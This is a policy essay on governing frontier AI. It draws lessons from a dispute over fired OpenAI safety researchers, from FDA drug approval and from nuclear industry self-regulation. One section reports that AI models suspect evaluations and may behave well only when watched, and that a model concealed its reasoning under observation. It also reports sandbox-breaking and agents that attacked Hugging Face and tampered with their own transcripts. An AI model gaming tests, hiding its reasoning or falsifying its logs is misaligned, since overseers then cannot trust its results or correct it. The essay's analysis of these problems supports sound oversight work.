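On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

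The three gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak wrote on X that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

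Outsiders can't settle this, because neither side has released the messages in question. A company must be able to dismiss someone who carelessly passes on secrets, even to a friendly evaluator, and OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing the details. But the evidence is also what you would expect if the company had punished people for being too open with METR.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right about the dismissals. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the three researchers fear a "chilling" effect. Employees who deal with outside evaluators now know that a colleague believes he lost his job over such contact, but they do not know what he was allowed to share, so they are likely to share less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing what employees may tell evaluators, without discussing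 the three cases.

In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI developers asked for whistleblower protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet covered by any law. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline may help a company learn about its own problems, but a government learns nothing from it unless the company passes the reports on.

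California has since adopted part of the idea. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors. The protection applies even if the company has broken no other law. But it does not extend to reports made to private evaluators such as METR, so the law would not clearly cover the kind of conversation that Korbak says he lost his job over. Adding evaluators to the permitted recipients would be a modest change. Companies could fairly ask evaluators to accept the same duty to protect secrets that officials have. A confidential channel like the one pilots use would cover some of the remaining cases.

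### AI models that suspect a test

The discussion so far assumes that the company knows the truth about its product. That assumption is becoming less safe because AI models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently when customers use it.

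Suppose a model would misbehave in one situation out of ten, but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, 100 test scenarios would almost certainly expose the misbehavior. If it suspects a test in 96 of them, only the other four can expose it, and the chance that they do is 34%. The developer could publish all 100 results honestly and still mislead the regulator. This is a worst case, because a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

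Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret for this reason. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this made its real behavior harder to predict. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving differently when it suspects a test, but probably not all of it, since Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well, at 3.3%, and expressed suspicion less often. Anthropic published both the score and the reason to doubt it, which is about as much as disclosure can achieve here.

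Examiners know about these suspicions largely because current models reason in text that people can read. That may not last, and if it doesn't, examiners won't be able to tell which of a model's good results to discount. Blumenthal notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew that someone was watching.

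Records of what a model did in real use are better evidence than a staged test because they capture the behavior that matters, but they can be manipulated too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a grader to read their transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with them. In at least 96 transcripts, some of the recorded commands were not the ones that had run. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but said they could have missed better ones.

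## What drug regulation shows about making companies prove safety

Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products and learn the results before anyone else. Since 1938, however, American law has required drug makers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe before they can sell it. The FDA's history is the longest record of how the power to withhold approval affects the evidence companies produce, and of the drawbacks of that power.

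### How the burden of proof moved to the companies

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. It sold the raspberry-flavored syrup without checking whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test, and FDA inspectors could seize the bottles only because the company had labeled the syrup an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

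The law Congress passed the next year required a company to file evidence that a drug was safe, and allowed the company to sell it unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Seidman writes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that much of this evidence was weak, closer to doctors' testimonials than to careful studies. The law also left tests on people almost unsupervised. A company could send an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigational" use, and the doctors did not have to tell patients that it was experimental.

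Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, exposed this gap. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market because its maker had not tested it adequately. But the FDA's power covered only sales, and the company had already distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors as an experiment. About 20,000 patients received the drug, and ten babies were born with deformities.

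The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments made companies submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and let the FDA change or stop a trial at any point. They ended the rule that approved new drugs automatically after 60 days. They also required companies to prove that a drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted this requirement because companies were charging high prices for nearly useless drugs. At his hearings, a former medical director of one company testified that "they market so many of their failures". The law passed because of thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but caused severe birth defects.

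### Why some drug makers wanted regulation

In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died after receiving a diphtheria treatment contaminated with tetanus. Large, established manufacturers supported a 1902 federal law that required makers of such products to have a license and accept inspections. As in Yandle's story of the bootleggers, they had both a good public reason and a selfish one. They wanted to restore public confidence, and they expected smaller competitors to struggle with the new standards.

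Although Peltzman was a leading critic of the 1962 law, his *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) suggests another reason. If doctors can't tell good new drugs from useless ones, they may distrust all of them. A private tester would struggle to solve this problem, because doctors could share its findings without paying and might not believe a verdict that drug companies had paid for. A public agency could therefore increase demand for new drugs by more than the cost of complying with its rules. Peltzman did not think this had happened. But by his argument, a company could want a strict regulator without wanting to exclude anyone, as long as customers trusted the regulator.

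Drug makers made a third bargain in 1992, when they agreed to pay the FDA fees in return for faster decisions.

### The evidence that the law produces

A company now tells the FDA what it plans to test, and on whom, before a trial begins, so it can't later pretend that it never ran a trial with a bad result. It then submits the results, including individual patient records that the agency's statisticians can reanalyze. After the drug goes on sale, the company reports harmful reactions.

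Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968. Page counts are a poor measure of quality, but the legal standard rose too. After 1962 companies needed "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which usually means trials that compare a drug with a placebo or another treatment. Officials still had to use judgment. A statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the trials he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards.

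AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats this production of knowledge as the most useful part of the FDA's example. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Seidman offers some evidence that companies disclose less without pressure from a regulator. In Latin America, where rules were looser, manufacturers generally made broader claims for their drugs than in the United States and said less about hazards that American law required them to disclose.

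Fines would probably not have had the same effect. The AI Now Institute points out that rich technology companies can budget for fines, whereas a company that can't sell its product earns nothing from it.

### How Merck's data on Vioxx misled doctors

A company that designs its own trials can report true results in a misleading way. Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Merck ran a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, in which half took Vioxx and half took an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but the article on the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* also reported 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and only four among those on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart.

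The article left out three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group that happened after the trial's cutoff date for counting heart problems, which was a month earlier than the cutoff for stomach problems. Its academic authors said the trial had set the date in advance, but the journal's editors later criticized the omission. With all 20 heart attacks included, Vioxx could be harmless only if naproxen prevented about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't settle the question. In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug.

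The FDA had access to Merck's data and had the full count by early 2001. But its powers after approval were weaker. It could not order Merck to change the label, and the two negotiated until April 2002 before the label warned of heart risks.

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, a review of 560 drugs found that the law did not change the overall time to a drug's first safety action, though some actions came earlier. This supports the AI Now Institute's view that a regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale. An AI law that lets companies release models first and relies on officials to correct mistakes later would give up most of that influence.

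### The cost in lost drugs

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs containing a new chemical substance each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law, Peltzman used data from before the law to fit an equation that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year. He attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the law.

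Losing these drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference. According to Seidman's summary of his estimates, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million from reduced competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

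The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that doctors learn within four years. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson told Peltzman about a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought they should rarely use it. The FDA's review of products approved between 1938 and 1962 supports Nelson. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Peltzman cited expert panels that found fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective, but he was counting new chemical substances. The FDA's review also covered the combinations and copies of older drugs that made up most new products before 1962. Introductions of these fell from about 298 a year to 94, and losing many of them probably did patients no harm.

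Peltzman's forecast also ignored other changes in the 1960s. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required, and chemists might already have made the easier discoveries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, compared the United States with Britain to separate these causes from regulation. British companies worked with the same science and British families had suffered directly from thalidomide, but until 1971 Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked. The table shows the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research in each country, with the late 1960s set at 100.

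| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the causes that Britain shared account for a threefold fall, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two. Using statistical models, Grabowski and colleagues similarly estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. They had only two years of British data from before 1962, so their baseline is uncertain. But they may have underestimated the American law's effect, because they attributed none of Britain's decline before 1971 to regulation, although Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963. Britain's sharper fall after 1971, when it tightened its own rules, also fits their explanation.

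A doubling of costs is a large increase, though less than Peltzman's method implied. It is harder to say whether patients lost overall. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the two countries and concluded that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs sooner than it had lost from side effects. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new drugs for heart and circulatory disease. Seidman's sources at the agency blamed one very suspicious official who could block them. After managers removed such bottlenecks, Wardell said that the FDA had "improved markedly". So some of the delay came from poor management, not from the standard of proof. But practolol, one of the British heart drugs that critics said Americans were missing, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

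Delay does the most harm in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The companies still tested the main vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before the FDA authorized them, so this finding supports speeding up reviews, not dropping the requirement that companies prove safety.

### Deadlines and fees

The average FDA review took 33 months in 1991. Under the 1992 bargain, companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the agency aimed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, which was six months for the most important drugs and at first 12 months for the others. By 2001 the average had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made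 Soon Before Deadlines* reports that by 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

The FDA could meet its deadline by either approving or rejecting a drug, so companies were paying for speed, not a favorable answer. But the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it was too slow. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether this pressure led to mistakes. Carpenter later corrected errors in their data. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports the revised figures: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. If the researchers had misclassified four of the 13, the first rate would drop to about 10%.

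A larger follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such rush before the deadlines. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious type of warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

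Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more problems, even if nobody hurried. The researchers tried to account for this by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should also have done badly, and the study counted those in the comparison group. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found clear errors in this dataset too. After correcting them and adding other plausible causes, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter also had his own conclusion to defend. The deadlines clearly changed when officials made their decisions, but it is still disputed whether they made those decisions worse.

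The AI Now Institute also worries that the FDA regularly has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees. This gives the companies a say in how their regulator spends money, and the same could happen to an AI regulator that got most of its funding from developers.

### Reputation as a defense against capture

Carpenter argues in his book *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA has had a strong reason to resist capture by drug companies, even though its officials deal with them every day. Its power depends on doctors, scientists, patients and legislators believing that it is competent and protects the public. Approving a dangerous drug damages that belief, so even officials who care only about the agency's standing will refuse a weak application. Refusing a dangerous drug can also bring rewards. After Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, President Kennedy gave her a medal,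 and Congress soon gave the FDA more power.

The same motive can make officials too cautious. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people and kill 50. An official who approves it may have to answer for 50 identifiable deaths, while one who refuses it will probably never hear from the families of the 1,000. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that the agency could not find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, but that hearings into its approvals were too frequent to count.

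Carpenter and colleagues also explain how deadlines can weaken the effect of reputation. A missed deadline is visible at once, but a poor decision may take years to embarrass an agency, if it ever does. An agency's audiences can also want different things. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its expert committee, and three of the advisers resigned. Marks (2022), in *Automating FDA Regulation*, describes complaints that the agency had given in to outside pressure, and notes that patient groups as well as companies had long pressed it for faster approvals. Because reputation can explain both resisting pressure and giving in to it, anyone using the theory needs to specify beforehand which audience officials will try to please.

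Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, thought Carpenter's book was too kind to the FDA. Carpenter replied to her review that the agency had more than doubled its warning letters about drug advertising since 2008. The increase shows that the agency was active, but not whether it was strict enough about approvals.

A new AI regulator would start without a reputation to protect. It would also have fewer independent experts judging its work than the FDA does. A large medical profession outside the drug companies judges the FDA's decisions, whereas most experts on frontier models work for the developers.

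### How far the lessons apply to AI

Approval works best when a product has a definite purpose. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if thalidomide "cured leukemia, it would be on the market today". The FDA later approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a different blood cancer in 2006, with strict controls to prevent pregnant women from taking it. The drug was acceptable as a cancer treatment, though not as a sedative, because officials could compare its dangers with a measured benefit.

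Some AI products fit this model. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, and officials can test whether such a device finds tumors more reliably than a doctor. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and the AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could list all its possible harms in advance. The institute thinks the rules that protect the financial system from collapse may be a better guide for such models. It adds that there is no agreed way to measure the models' benefits, so a regulator would have trouble deciding which risks are worth taking.

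Drug trials count outcomes that matter to patients, such as heart attacks. Nobody can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes, so developers use substitutes, such as a model's score on hacking problems or biology questions. Drug researchers call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint. The FDA approved aducanumab based on one, without clear evidence that patients got better. A safety score can also mislead if it improves while the danger stays the same.

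In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell warned against making a simple copy of drug approval for AI. One difficulty is that an AI product is hard to define. A drug's chemical formula stays the same after approval, but developers update their models, and customers retrain them or connect them to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Responsibility for AI is also spread among many companies. Doctors and insurers support the FDA's work because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust. The AI Now Institute finds that AI has no equally developed second check.

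Carpenter and Ezell also point to risks that spread from one person to another, and to harms too uncertain to assign a probability. Both make testing harder, but risks that spread also strengthen the case for a public decision. Wardell wanted doctors to weigh a drug's risks for each patient, which is reasonable when the patient bears most of the danger. But a customer who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers endangers other people who have no say in the choice.

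For AI companies, delay would probably be a greater burden than the expense of proving safety. Even $100 million of extra testing would add only a few percent to the cost of a frontier model, whereas the 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the average FDA review grew from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. A patent can protect a drug's sales for years after such a wait, but a frontier model would be obsolete by then.

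Thalidomide offers the most direct lesson for AI, because doctors handed out the tablets before approval. An AI law that applied only at release would leave the same gap, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. *Certified Safe* would close the gap by requiring a plan before training, much as the 1962 law closed it for drugs. A drug's first human trial usually involves only a few dozen people, but starting small would protect the public less with AI because a model that escapes from a test can reach computers anywhere.

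Requiring records would be an easier first step than requiring approval. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style documentation alone would be a large improvement, because it would make developers examine their own work and give investigators records to check after an accident. Carpenter and Ezell expect that experience with other rules, along with better tests, could remove some of the obstacles to approval. The FDA reviewed safety applications for 24 years before Congress asked it to judge whether drugs worked.

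## What nuclear power shows about companies policing one another

American nuclear power is the best-known case of self-regulation working in a dangerous industry. Its first regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to promote the industry as well as keep it safe, and Congress eventually broke it up. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran the plants also began to inspect one another.

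### A regulator with two jobs

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep making nuclear weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that one agency could not do all three. Officials feared losing what Commissioner Thomas Murray called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, thought the greatest hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would stop the technology before it got started.

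In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June the AEC's chairman let slip to Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet granted a permit. The commissioners granted it on 2 August by three votes to one, with Murray, who had warned about the race, voting against. The permit required the company to settle the safety questions before it started the reactor. The commissioners refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

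The AEC did take safety seriously, and its staff often imposed requirements that the industry opposed. But Walker and Wellock write that officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that somebody would build the reactors. After the 1956 dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Congress split the agency in 1974, after years of controversy over cooling systems, radiation and waste, and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety. President Nixon wanted a new agency so that plants would be licensed faster during the energy crisis.

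The three main frontier AI bills of December 2026 would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Officials there could face much the same pressures as the Atomic Energy Commission did, with China as the rival instead of the Soviet Union.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Separating the two jobs did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time because the reactor was at low power, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

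The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation, but about 144,000 people left the area, and the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses to new plants for months, whoever owned them. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* because one company's mistake could ruin all the others.

The operators responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes it as a private regulator that the companies it regulates pay for. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral, because the navy had run reactors with an extraordinary safety record. INPO works roughly as follows:

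1. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watching the work and interviewing everyone from operators to executives.
2. INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It tells the company but not the public.
3. The chief executives of all the operators meet to discuss the results. Those with poor plants have to explain to the rest what went wrong and how they will fix it.
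4. The insurance company that the operators jointly own requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
5. If a company still does not improve, INPO can go to the NRC, which can close the plant. It had done this twice by the time of King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Unlike FINRA, INPO cannot fine anyone, and no agency has to approve its standards. It relies on embarrassment, money and the NRC. Michael Morris, who ran a large utility, told Claims Journal, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately" (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

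Government regulators know less about a plant than its operator does. Peer inspectors narrow that gap, because someone who runs a reactor knows where another operator might hide a problem. Keeping their findings secret probably makes staff more candid with them, but it also keeps outsiders from learning that a plant has a bad rating.

### Why a company would pay to watch its neighbors

Suppose a $30 million repair would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident. The accident would cost the plant's owner $10 billion and cost each of 50 other operators $1 billion in closures and new rules. The repair saves the owner only $10 million in expected losses, so the owner has no financial reason to pay for it. But it saves the other operators $50 million in total, so they have good reason to make the owner do it. Each gains only $1 million, which would not pay for its own inspectors, so they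 need a shared body like INPO.

Competition can reverse this. If each of the other companies expected to take $1.5 billion of business from the damaged company, each would have a net gain from the accident. American utilities could rarely take business from one another in 1979, because most had a regional monopoly.

A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes nuclear operators share the cost of one another's accidents. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and a General Electric executive told Congress that his company would stop work on a plant near Chicago without more protection. Congress responded in 1957 with $500 million of government cover, and in 1975 it began to shift that cost to the industry. Today, if the damage exceeds the $500 million of insurance that a large plant must carry, every operator owes up to about $158 million for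 each of its reactors, payable over several years. Across some 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

No accident has yet triggered these payments. The act gives each operator a reason to worry about the others, but it charges careful and careless companies the same amount per reactor. It also caps what the industry must pay, which weakens an operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents at its own plant.

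### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. Utility officials give INPO much of the credit, according to Claims Journal. But the figure was still about 57% in 1987, eight years after INPO's founding, according to federal statistics. Most of the rise came later, when states were opening electricity markets to competition and larger companies were buying up plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that those two changes raised output at the affected plants by about 10%.

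Running time is also a poor measure of safety, since a plant can run longer by skipping an inspection. The number of automatic emergency shutdowns is a better measure, and it fell much sooner, from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

That timing is consistent with INPO's influence, but government regulation was changing too. Walker and Wellock report that the NRC tightened its rules on operator training, stationed at least two of its inspectors at each site, and set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements and tougher enforcement. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison.

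The industry's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had more force once the government had closed the plant. INPO had been criticizing Peach Bottom for years without much effect when the NRC shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

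### Davis-Besse in 2002

In August 2001 the NRC warned operators that metal tubes in the lids of some reactors could crack and leak. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, preferred to wait for its next refueling. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

In March, workers found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. The industry had known since the 1980s that boric acid could do this, and rust had been clogging the plant's air filters for years. INPO had not found the problem during its visits. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy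 the cost of an early shutdown. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

A second set of inspectors adds less protection when both sets rely on what the company tells them. If INPO and the NRC each had a 20% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. If the same false record misled both, they could both miss it close to 20% of the time.

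### Responsible Care, a program without penalties

American chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members were supposed to keep reducing waste, but each decided by how much. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

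King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used federally required reports on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Members, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with and improved more slowly. After 1990 the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than two.

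Members may have looked dirtier because they reported more honestly, and the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Their results are therefore better evidence that the program did not help than that it did harm. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data to 2001 and a better method of accounting for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%.

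In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated with their main method that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Their second method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A plausible reason that accidents fell while pollution did not is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

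By 2002 the association had responded to its critics by replacing the old codes and requiring outside checks of plant security (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Outside certification of the whole program became compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants before and after this requirement and found no significant effect on accidents. Audits may achieve little if companies that fail them face few consequences.

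Responsible Care may even have weakened the companies' reason to police one another. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the industry set up the program, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. If the public trusts a program's members, those members have less to lose from another company's accident, whether or not anyone has become safer. King and Lenox saw this danger in any trade association, since it can protect its members by influencing public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem.

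### Fukushima and a captured regulator

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade". The plant's owner, TEPCO, and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could knock out all its power, but the agency had not made TEPCO prepare for one. Precautions against severe accidents were largely voluntary. TEPCO was supposed to finish reviewing the plant's earthquake safety by June 2009 but had privately postponed this until 2016.

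The commission called this regulatory capture. The utilities had lobbied together against new rules, partly because the rules might have interrupted operations or helped people who were suing the utilities. The safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, just as the AEC's safety officials had worked for the agency that promoted the industry. The commission documented both the utilities' influence and the harm to the public, which makes this a much clearer case of capture than anything yet alleged about frontier AI.

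*Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima* lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the weaknesses that investigators found after both Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Japan's operators had set up their own peer-review body in 2005. There were only about ten of them, nearly all with regional monopolies, and the accident at one affected them all, with every reactor in the country stopped by May 2012, but the main thing they lacked was a regulator that any of them feared.

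### Four conditions, applied to frontier AI

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute INPO's success to the small number of companies, the weak competition among them, and the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A fourth condition was that an accident at one company would hurt them all. Without that, the companies would have had no reason to start INPO.

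| | Shared fate | Number of companies | Direct competition | Regulator they feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear operators | Strong | Several dozen | Weak at first | Yes |
| Responsible Care | Strong after Bhopal | 130 to 160 members | Strong | Not behind the program's codes |
| Japanese nuclear operators before 2011 | Strong | About ten | Weak | No |
| Frontier developers | Partial | About a dozen | Very strong | Not yet |

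Frontier developers share some of the consequences of an accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, Amodei used the incident to argue that the whole industry should slow down, and the bills in Congress would bind every developer. But nobody suspended the other companies' releases the way the NRC had suspended licenses, and an unhappy OpenAI customer could move to Anthropic the same day. A law could make developers share more of the consequences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, includes a proposal to adapt nuclear liability rules to AI catastrophes. If five developers had to cover $15 billion of damage equally, each would owe $3 billion for a disaster at any one of them, and would probably want to send inspectors to the others.

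Frontier AI best meets the condition on the number of companies. The Frontier Model Forum already includes most of the American developers but not the Chinese ones. Nuclear operators faced a similar division. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 turned public opinion against reactors in many countries, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a world association in 1989 to review one another's plants.

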